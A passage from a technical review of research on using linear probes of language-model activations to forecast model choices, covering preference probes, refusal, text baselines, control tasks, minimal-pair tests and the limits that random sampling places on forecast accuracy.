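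These results make simple topic recognition an unlikely explanation, but don't rule it out. The correlations combine predictions from all the left-out topics, so they mix differences between topics with differences within them. The text encoder also had only 8 billion parameters and may simply have represented the tasks less well than the larger models did.

Gilg and colleagues ran a stronger test by keeping the task the same and changing the preference. When they added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices on matching tasks. The correlation was still 0.86 for unrelated kinds of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. They also changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the person described either loved or disliked a topic. When they compared the two versions,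 the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A fixed description of the task can't explain these changes, although Gilg and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out some explanations based on instruction following.

They also steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the other's. Across the range of strengths shown, the chance that the model chose the steered task went from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. They chose that range after seeing some of the results, but such a large effect is unlikely to depend on this. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate. Even in Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, not at layer 32, where the probe generalised best.

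The probe may also detect something broader than a preference between tasks. It gave clearly different scores to true and false statements, although it was trained on choices between tasks. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent "what is good" and "what is true" along a shared axis. A probe that reads such an axis can still predict choices if the model usually chooses the options that score well on it.

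### Risk, generosity and politics

Most work on other kinds of preference tests whether researchers can change a model's choices, not whether they can predict them. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways of finding a direction for risk-taking in Gemma-2-9B. One method used the model's behaviour, measured by its certainty equivalents, which are the sure amounts it treats as equal in value to a gamble. Another took the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Directions based on measured behaviour steered the model better in risky decisions, judgements of risk and writing about risky events. This is a reason to train probes on a model's actual choices rather than on prompts that describe an attitude.

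Researchers often measure generosity with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money. It gave away 46.4% on average without a persona, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. To find features that differed between the generous and selfish conditions, they used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct an activation instead of an MLP's output.

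Zhang and colleagues gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the activity of one group of these features with its values from the selfish condition. This cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when they did the same to an equally large random sample of the less relevant features. A steering vector built from the Dictator Game also worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player, adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The vector hardly changed the answers to three numerical reasoning questions.

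This is good evidence that the games share some internal features, but it doesn't show how well reading those features would predict what the model gives without steering. Steering also had uneven effects in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026). Adding an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but subtracting a large multiple of it also made the model more generous in two games. At high strengths in either direction, the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice.

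Political leaning is harder to separate from the topic of a text. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which political perspectives corresponded to roughly linear directions in activations. Such a direction could identify a conservative argument without predicting whether the model will agree with it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) found that prompting changed models' positions on some issues but not others. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. A forecast that ignored the prompt's language could therefore be wrong even if it correctly identified the issue.

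### Another persona or another wording

Utilities fitted under one persona can be almost useless for predicting choices under another. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

A probe might do better, because the persona changes the activations it reads. Gilg and colleagues took their probe, trained on Gemma without a persona, and applied it to activations from six prompted personas. The hardest case was an evil character whose utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default ones. The probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's utilities, so it picked up some of the change. But a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation in utilities, which is far too little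 for reliable forecasts.

Probes trained on one persona and tested on another reached an average correlation of about 0.44 across all pairs. Their predictions usually resembled the preferences of the training persona more than those of the test persona. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. An operator who expects a model to play several roles should therefore train the probe on several personas.

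A probe's scores also depend on where in the conversation it reads the activations. By default, Gemma's probe scored harmless requests above harmful ones on the same topics. Under the evil persona, this order reversed when the probe read the activations after a reply that fulfilled the request. When it read them at the end of the user's prompt, where a forecast would be most useful, harmless requests still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

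The probe failed more seriously when training changed the model's weights. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen further until it behaved like a sadist, and the original probe's predictions then correlated at −0.10 with the new model's utilities. A new probe trained on the sadistic model reached 0.71, so its preferences were still readable, but along a different direction. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe transferred partly to personas that other researchers had trained into the weights.

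A change of wording usually affects a model's preferences less than a change of persona. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. But each utility summarises many repeated answers, with the options presented in both orders, so it can stay the same even if the answer to a particular question changes.

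### Are there stable preferences to read?

Some researchers doubt that these answers express preferences at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between sooner and later rewards. In the worst cases, a model chose the same reward in fewer than 10% of pairs after the two options swapped places. The paper argues that a model whose choice flips is responding to the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a similar objection to surveys of models' cultural values, which often lack checks on whether the answers depend on the survey's design.

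Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model that always chooses the first option may be expressing indifference. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" regardless of which was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always chose the car. Treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in many models. This explanation is convincing when the two options are close in value, but less so for a model that follows the order in more than 90% of pairs, since that model would have to be indifferent in almost every comparison.

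Even if the reply is right, a forecaster still has to account for order. In the $3,000 example, the utilities predict a 50% chance of each choice, but anyone who knows that GPT-4o favours "A" here can predict its answer in both orders. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, include this in their model of choice. Writing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the utilities of the first and second options and $\alpha$ for the pull towards the first position, the probability of choosing the first is

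$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \alpha)}}.$$

With equal utilities and $\alpha = 2$, the model chooses the first option 88% of the time.

The other main reply is that larger models are more consistent. A model's preferences form a cycle if it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no single ranking can reproduce. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models. In a study of 20 models that had to begin the task they chose, Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Several of those models still had large position biases, which the researchers removed before calculating preference strength.

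Consistent choices are easier to predict, but consistency does not show that a model values anything. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) includes comparisons of population sizes alongside jokes and moral dilemmas. Correct answers about which population is larger will contain no cycles, but they reflect factual knowledge rather than preference. The paper also finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, so a single utility for each option misses some of the predictable pattern in those choices.

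A utility can also predict one kind of choice well and fail on another. Utilities that had accurately predicted models' held-out choices did not help predict how well the models would write. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

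Models' choices in questionnaires similarly differ from what they do in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to direct questions suggested more concern for others and the environment than their play did, but choices in one game helped predict choices in another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also found that preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. The best training labels for a probe are therefore choices as similar as possible to the ones it will forecast.

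Even an accurate reading of how good each option is may not be enough to predict which one the model will take. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied agents whose actions have consequences over many steps, and found that linear probes could decode the relative values of the available actions even when the agent preferred a worse one. These values measure how much an action helps the agent succeed at its task, not how much the agent likes it, but they present the same forecasting problem as the chess solutions that Leela computed and then did not play.

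## Does a probe read the decision or only the question?

Suppose researchers give a model 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and record how it responds:

| Prompts | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 |

A probe that detects only harmfulness will forecast the response correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases, giving it an accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95. But it will be wrong about all 50 prompts where the model departs from the pattern. A probe that tracked the response itself and made some random errors could have the same accuracy, so researchers can't tell from the score which kind they have. The same doubt applies to forecasts of answers, tool calls and preferences, because a question often makes one response much more likely than the others.

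### Classifiers that see only the text

If a classifier can predict the response from the prompt's words as well as a probe can from the activations, the activations have added nothing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a simple classifier of this kind. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression. Many probes are also logistic regressions, so the main difference is the input. The paper also tests versions that use word pairs, short character sequences or only the prompt's length, and takes the best of all these classifiers as its baseline.

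Word counts are a weak baseline. They ignore word order and most of a sentence's meaning, so a probe may beat them only because activations summarise the question better. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how well activations predict later events in a story, used a stronger baseline. A separate model turned exactly the same text into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the activations counted as better only if they beat two such summaries. Beating them would still show only an advantage over those particular summaries, as the study acknowledges, because another method of summarising the text might capture the same information.

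Researchers can learn more by asking what activations add to everything else they can measure. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict where a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a TF-IDF classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline built on the model's uncertainty, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding activations to a combination of the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137, so it remains unclear whether the activations helped.

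A text baseline can also change how one interprets a probe that seems to work. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would choose to speak in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned about the choice, the probe predicted it barely better than the text baseline did. The same activations revealed much more about what kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, than about the model's choice. This information was easiest to read before the reasoning and became harder to read as the reasoning went on.

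### Random labels

A probe might also learn the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that labelled words by part of speech, using vectors from an older language model called ELMo. For their control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo would not have encoded these random labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label.

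They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was barely more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly affected its accuracy on the real task.

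*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language and easy for a probe that only memorises, because a word like "love" always has the same label in a control task, though it can be a noun or a verb in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

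For forecasting decisions, the larger problem with random labels is that they don't test whether a probe has learned the question's harmfulness instead of the model's decision. Harmfulness is a consistent pattern, so a linear probe could learn it easily and still do badly on random labels. That probe would count as highly selective even though it would miss all 50 exceptions.

Researchers can adapt the method to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted success from activations at different positions in a chain of thought. Some positions succeeded more often than others, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. The study trained control probes on labels shuffled between questions at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC was higher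 than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain that gap, but the difficulty of the questions might, because the shuffling also removed any link between difficulty and success.

### Prompts where the response breaks the pattern

The simplest test in the opening example is to score the probe only on the 50 exceptions. A probe for harmfulness gets all of them wrong, while a probe that tracks the response should get most of them right. Zhao and colleagues separated the representations of harmfulness and refusal in this way.

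Because exceptions are scarce, labelling errors matter more here than in an ordinary test. If 2% of the labels were wrong, 19 of the 950 ordinary cases would be mislabelled as exceptions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. The paper sampled eight responses to each prompt and labelled refusal and harm separately, because a response that doesn't refuse doesn't necessarily comply.

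The small number of exceptions also makes the result imprecise. A probe that correctly forecasts 20 of 25 exceptions has an accuracy of 80% on them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. A probe trained on all 1,000 prompts will probably learn to detect harmfulness, since harmfulness matches the decision 95% of the time. Training on equal numbers of prompts from the four cells of the table avoids this, because harmfulness then doesn't predict the decision, but it leaves only 100 prompts.

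Even a good score on the exceptions doesn't rule out that the probe is reading some other property of the question. If a model refuses harmless prompts mainly when they contain words like "kill", a probe that detects alarming words will predict those refusals. Researchers can balance their data only for the properties they think of.

### Several responses to the same prompt

When the program samples its tokens at random, one prompt can lead to both a refusal and an answer, or to both a right and a wrong solution. Comparing these responses with each other holds every property of the question fixed at once. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the usual way of calculating AUROC hides this comparison. AUROC is based on pairs of one success and one failure. If $\lambda$ is the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

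$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. Pairing each success with each failure gives 100 pairs, and in 18 of them both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor based only on which problem is easier gives both attempts in such a pair the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5. It ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so its overall AUROC is 0.90, even though it uses no information about how any attempt is going. In a study with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the overall score contains no within-problem comparisons.

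Bulut closely reconstructed a published test in which a probe predicts success after the first few tokens of reasoning. The overall AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to the 0.84 David had reported for maths problems. Among solutions to the same problem, it was 0.496, indistinguishable from guessing. In another set of 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the solution's text reached 0.873. Bulut also tested whether early signals from inside two small models improved on a question-only baseline. The signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a useful improvement remains possible.

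Other studies have found that probes can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question, and its probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones much more often than chance, though less well than the probe's overall score suggested. Counting how often the model gave the same answer worked about as well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe compared right and wrong answers to the same question after 48 tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.740. A word-count classifier that read the same 48 tokens did as well. Comparing answers to the same question ruled out question difficulty as the explanation, but the text the model had already written could still explain the result.

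*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled both refusals and answers to the same prompt and placed probes at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the response. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and less well in Mistral-7B, where one outcome was much more common. By the tenth token, however, a reader could often make the same prediction from the text, since a refusal may begin with an apology.

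Comparing repeated samples of one prompt can't test a forecast made before the model writes anything. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe there gives every run the same score and has a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if it correctly predicts which response is more likely. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) separates the prompt stage from the chain-of-thought stage by sampling five chains of thought for each prompt and five responses after each chain. This identifies both prompts that nearly always lead to refusal and chains of thought that always do.

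### A digit that ordinary probes miss

Two prompts that differ in a single token form a minimal pair. Any difference between their later activations must come from that token, so researchers can find its effect even if it is much smaller than the differences between questions.

Shalev Merin used this to test whether a failed probe shows that information is absent. The information was the last digit of a number in a maths word problem. The model didn't have to compute this digit, only to pass it on from one token to later ones. Shalev Merin wrote ten versions of each problem, one for each digit, and recorded the activation $h_d$ at the last prompt token. Subtracting the average of the ten versions,

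$$\tilde{h}_d = h_d - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9} h_j,$$

removes whatever the versions share and leaves the effect of the digit. A probe trained on these differences was then tested on problems it had not seen. An ordinary probe had to read the digit from one prompt at a time. Guessing gives 0.10.

| Model | Training questions for ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe | Probe on minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
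| Ouro-1.4B | 5,249 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 45,249 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,249 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45,249 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The digit was present in the activations of all four models, but ordinary probes mostly missed it. Changing the digit moves the activation only slightly, and the activation also varies a lot between questions along the same directions. An ordinary probe read the digits almost perfectly in bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where little besides the numbers changes.

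A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has not yet settled on a response. In Xu and colleagues' parity task, for example, the models' failure to answer without reasoning is stronger evidence of this than the probe's chance-level score. However, Shalev Merin demonstrated the problem only for a digit copied from the prompt, and no one has tested whether computed values in language models can be equally hard to read. The minimal-pair probe also cannot replace a forecast, because it needs all ten versions of the question.

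The same experiment weakens the evidence from successful probes. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches and varied their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, a minimal-pair probe could read the colour from the activations at the end of the prompt with at least 99% accuracy. If the activations encode even irrelevant words, a probe that seems to read a value the model has computed may instead be computing that value from the inputs.

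### Copied, combined, computed or used

To separate these possibilities, Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems such as this one: Maya has $a$ stickers, a friend gives her $b$ more, and she uses $c$. The model writes only the final answer, $a+b-c$, so the sum $a+b$ never appears in the text.

The first test checks whether the activations only store separate copies of the digits $a$ and $b$. If so, a linear probe on the activations could do no better than a linear probe given the two digits directly. Shalev Merin calls the second probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. Just before the last digit of the answer, a probe for $a+b$ beat its ceiling by 0.207, so the activations must combine the two digits in some way.

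But the network could combine $a$ and $b$ without calculating their sum. A general mixture of the two would let a probe read many functions of them, and a probe for $a-b$ also beat its ceiling, by 0.082, although these problems never required the difference. Shalev Merin therefore wrote matching problems in which the friend takes $b$ stickers away. If the network computes the value it needs, the sum should stand out in the original problems and the difference in the new ones. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations the sum and the difference each explained after Shalev Merin removed the effects of the copied digits and the answer.

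| Problem | Explained by $a+b$ | Explained by $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gives $b$ stickers | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Friend takes $b$ stickers | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The value the problem needs explains more than the other value does, by 0.002 in the first row and 0.007 in the second. Averaging the two leads cancels any fixed bias toward sums or differences. The average lead is 0.0045, nearly two thirds of what the needed values explain on average. That share is above the 30% threshold that Shalev Merin had set using simulated activations that mixed the digits without computing either value.

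The result is still hard to interpret because the signal is under 1% of the remaining variation and $a+b$ also equals the final answer plus $c$. The network might have computed the answer by another route, and the probe might be picking up a mixture of that answer and a copy of $c$. An earlier version of the test, based on accuracy, had failed to detect a value that a model was about to write. In small transformers built to check the new version, the test detected the value wherever it was present, whether or not the network used it there.

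Another way to test whether the model uses the value is to replace the part of an activation that lies along the value's directions with the same part from another problem. If the model uses the value, its output should change to match the replacement. These directions overlap with those of the copied digits, so Shalev Merin first removes the overlap. In an arithmetic task for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the directions for a sub-answer changed what the model wrote in 30% of pairs with the overlap left in, but in 2% with it removed. In the sticker problems, replacing the directions for $a+b$ changed the digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, so it is unclear whether Ouro uses the sum.

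### Readable in two places, used in one

These tests mean little unless they can detect a value that a model certainly uses. Shalev Merin checked this with prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country and then its capital, but it never writes the country's name.

At the city's last token, replacing the country's directions with those from another prompt changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing the whole activation did so in 85%, and replacing random directions never did. At the prompt's last token, a simple classifier identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the country's directions there had no effect, and neither did replacing the whole activation in any tested layer up to layer 20. A researcher who probed only the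 end of the prompt would therefore have found the country easily, but at a position where the model no longer used it to produce the answer.

The country is a strong signal, so this success doesn't show that the test would detect a signal as faint as the sum in the sticker problems.

### The arithmetic retest

Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out sub-answers only while they write the chain of thought. Shalev Merin later tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems. The most informative experiments used problems that the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, so it had to compute everything internally.

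The problems $a=1+b$, $b=3+2$ and $a=2+b$, $b=3+1$ both have the answer 6. Shalev Merin replaced the first problem's activations with the second's, in every layer, at the five tokens between the equation for $b$ and the token just before the answer. If these tokens carried the value of $b$ on its own, the model should have added the first problem's 1 to the second problem's 4 and written 5. In pairs like this, it gave the predicted answer only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. As a check, replacing the activations at the digit that differed in the equation for $b$ produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

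This design can't detect a final answer that the model has computed early, because the two problems have the same answer and swapping it changes nothing. A further experiment used pairs of problems with different answers but the same number to add to $b$. Replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is clearly above zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer, and either an early answer or copies of the digits could have caused it.

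The retest therefore supports what Kudo and colleagues reported about sub-answers carried on their own, but it does not rule out a weak early trace of the final answer. It covers only one model and single-digit problems, and it could not determine what the model holds in advance when it does write a chain of thought. Probe results alone could have been misleading. At the last prompt token, a probe identified the sub-answer up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, but replacing the whole activation at that token almost never changed the answer.

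### Is there a line between the question and the decision?

For a given model, the prompt fixes every activation at its last token, along with the probabilities for the next one. Anything a probe finds there about the decision is therefore also a fact about the prompt. In terms of mutual information, if $X$ is the prompt, $h$ the activation and $Y$ the response, then

$$I(h;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

A capable enough text-only classifier could match any probe, since it could run a copy of the model. A text baseline therefore measures how well a particular classifier can predict the response from the prompt alone, not whether the activations contain information missing from the prompt. A probe for refusal on early layers would still have to compute what the request means and how this model treats such requests. By the later layers, the network has done more of this computation, and one direction may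 be enough to predict refusal.

The opening example also separates reading the question from reading the decision too sharply. If a model refuses prompts because it represents them as harmful, that representation helps produce the decision. For most of the 475 harmful prompts the model refused, a harmfulness probe may be reading a cause of the refusal. The probe fails on the 50 exceptions because something else also affects the response.

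Researchers can test whether a reading follows the prompt or the model by changing the model's weights and keeping the prompts the same. A reading of the question should stay the same, while a reading of the decision should change with the response. By this standard, even the representation of refusal that Zhao and colleagues found is doubtful as a reading of the decision, because they report that it changed little when they trained models to accept harmful requests.

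## How far does random sampling limit a forecast?

Even a perfect reading of a model's activations may not predict what the model writes, because the program running it usually draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the top-scoring token. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the program picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

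Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1. The program picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit, which researchers call greedy decoding.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt in a share $p$ of runs, whatever reasoning it writes on the way. The activations at the end of the prompt contain no information about the random draws still to come. A forecaster who predicts "yes" with probability $q$ will be right with probability

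$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so it peaks at $q=1$ or $q=0$. The best strategy is therefore always to predict the more likely answer, which is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Averaging this probability over all the prompts in a test gives the highest expected accuracy possible for a forecast made from the prompt.

If half the prompts lead to "yes" 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the ceiling on expected accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6)/2, or 75%. AUROC is limited too, because 60% of the "yes" answers come from the first group and 80% of the "no" answers from the second. A probe that output every $p$ exactly would rank 48% of the yes–no pairs correctly and tie on another 44%, for an AUROC of 0.70. A researcher might wrongly attribute that score to a flaw in the probe.

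Random sampling puts a low limit on how accurately some real decisions can be forecast. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate and selected eight prompts on which its answer varied. It answered "yes" 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Given those figures, the expected accuracy of any forecast from the prompt is at most about 65%. Most decisions are probably easier to forecast, because the researchers chose these prompts for their variability.

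The ceiling assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the random draws. Computers usually generate them from a starting number called the seed, so someone with the seed and an exact copy of the model and its software could reproduce the response.

### Forecasting a probability

A probe cannot forecast the random draws made during sampling, so it should predict $p$, the probability that the model makes a given decision. Researchers can estimate $p$ for each prompt by running that prompt many times. With 100 runs, the standard error is at most five percentage points.

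Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration isn't enough. Forecasting 75% for every prompt in the example is perfectly calibrated, yet it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), also penalises this failure. Its expected value for a single prompt is

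$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from random sampling, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's error. A lower score is better.

| Forecast of "yes" for the two groups | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 0.165 |
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 100% and 100% | 75% | 0.250 |

All three forecasters predict "yes" for every prompt, so they have the same accuracy. Differences in probability matter most for rare, harmful actions. If a model takes such an action in 10% of runs on one prompt and 0.1% on another, "no" is the more likely outcome for both. But over 1,000 runs of each prompt, the model will take about 100 harmful actions on the first and about one on the second.

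### Finding the token that changes the outcome

The probability of an answer changes as the model writes. Let $p_t$ be the probability of "yes" given the text before position $t$, and $p_{t,w}$ the probability if the next token is $w$. Then

$$p_t = \sum_w P(w)\,p_{t,w}.$$

If $p_t$ starts at 0.5, it must reach 0 or 1 by the time the model has answered, and the sampled tokens determine which. It can get there in one jump or many small steps.

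*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls a token that causes a large jump in the outcome probabilities a forking token. In the paper's example, a model asked for the British head of state may first write that the year is 2021 or 2024, and then answer Queen Elizabeth or King Charles. Suppose "2021" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to Elizabeth 95% of the time, while "2024" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to her 5% of the time. Before this token, the chance of Elizabeth is 41%, so the best forecast is right 59% of the time. After it, the best forecast is right 95% of the time.

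To find such tokens in GPT-3.5, the researchers first generated a response greedily. Then, at each position, they tried the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the response 30 times from each. They weighted the final answers by the model's probabilities to get an outcome distribution for that position, and used a statistical model to find points where this distribution changed abruptly. Analysing one response took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions per task.

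The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero on a simple task about coin flips to 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names. It was 7% for short stories, 27% to 32% on two sets of maths problems and one of multi-step trivia, and 43% on MMLU questions.

One trivia question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start of the response, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The greedy response named Mia Sara instead, and from that point the outcome distribution concentrated on the wrong answer. Greedy decoding removes the limit that random sampling places on forecast accuracy, but it can produce a different answer from the one the model would give most often when sampling. A probe trained on greedy answers, as in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, may therefore mispredict a model's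 answers in ordinary use.

Some forks occur at tokens that look unimportant. In one maths problem, GPT-3.5's most likely answer depended on whether it wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a similar case from Llama-3.2-3B, which put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When an intervention made "invited" the most likely next token instead of the comma, the model counted correctly.

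Most tokens matter less than these examples suggest. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 continuations per alternative, and with 1,000 on two questions. The outcome curves became smooth except at a few forks. With 30 continuations, an outcome whose true probability is 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some of the smaller jumps in the earlier data were probably noise. The new study used only multiple-choice questions and fairly short responses, and forks may be more common in longer responses.

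*Forking Fast* also offers a method that takes less compute and pools results from neighbouring positions between forks. Its estimates are useful, but its uncertainty intervals are poorly calibrated. On the questions used to develop the method, the 90% intervals covered the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time.

### Do activations foresee the alternatives?

A probe that could read the outcome distribution would avoid most of this resampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict this distribution from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at each token of its responses to ten maths questions (*Are language models aware of the road not taken?*). They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the real one. The probes scored 0.11, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that put all its probability on the most common answer.

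The text written so far also helps predict the outcome. To measure how much, the researchers ran the same text through a different model, Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on its activations scored 0.19. The gap between this score and that of the Llama probes suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its own likely answers that is harder to get from the text.

But the evidence is weak. Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out tokens, apparently from the same responses as the training tokens. Since outcome curves are mostly smooth, neighbouring tokens have nearly the same outcome distribution, and a probe could score well by identifying which part of a response a token came from. The Gemma probes had the same advantage, but Gemma is a smaller model and may represent the text less well. Testing the probes on new questions would be more convincing.

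The researchers also steered the model towards particular answers from different points in a response. In a problem about reselling a book, steering towards "3% profit" often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never worked afterwards. Across that response, the success rate of steering had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability that the model would answer "3% profit" without steering. This agrees with the tool-call experiments, in which steering seemed to work mainly on decisions that were still open, although the steering study covered only four questions.

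A model's uncertainty may also be readable and alterable. *U-Space* (2026) reads it token by token during reasoning, and reports that steering along a direction for ambiguity made a model less confident about the part of the text where it was applied. Random sampling still limits the forecast, though. Before the program draws the word, a probe might show that "profit" and "loss" are both possible and how likely each is, but it can't show which one will be drawn.

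### Which sentences decide the outcome?

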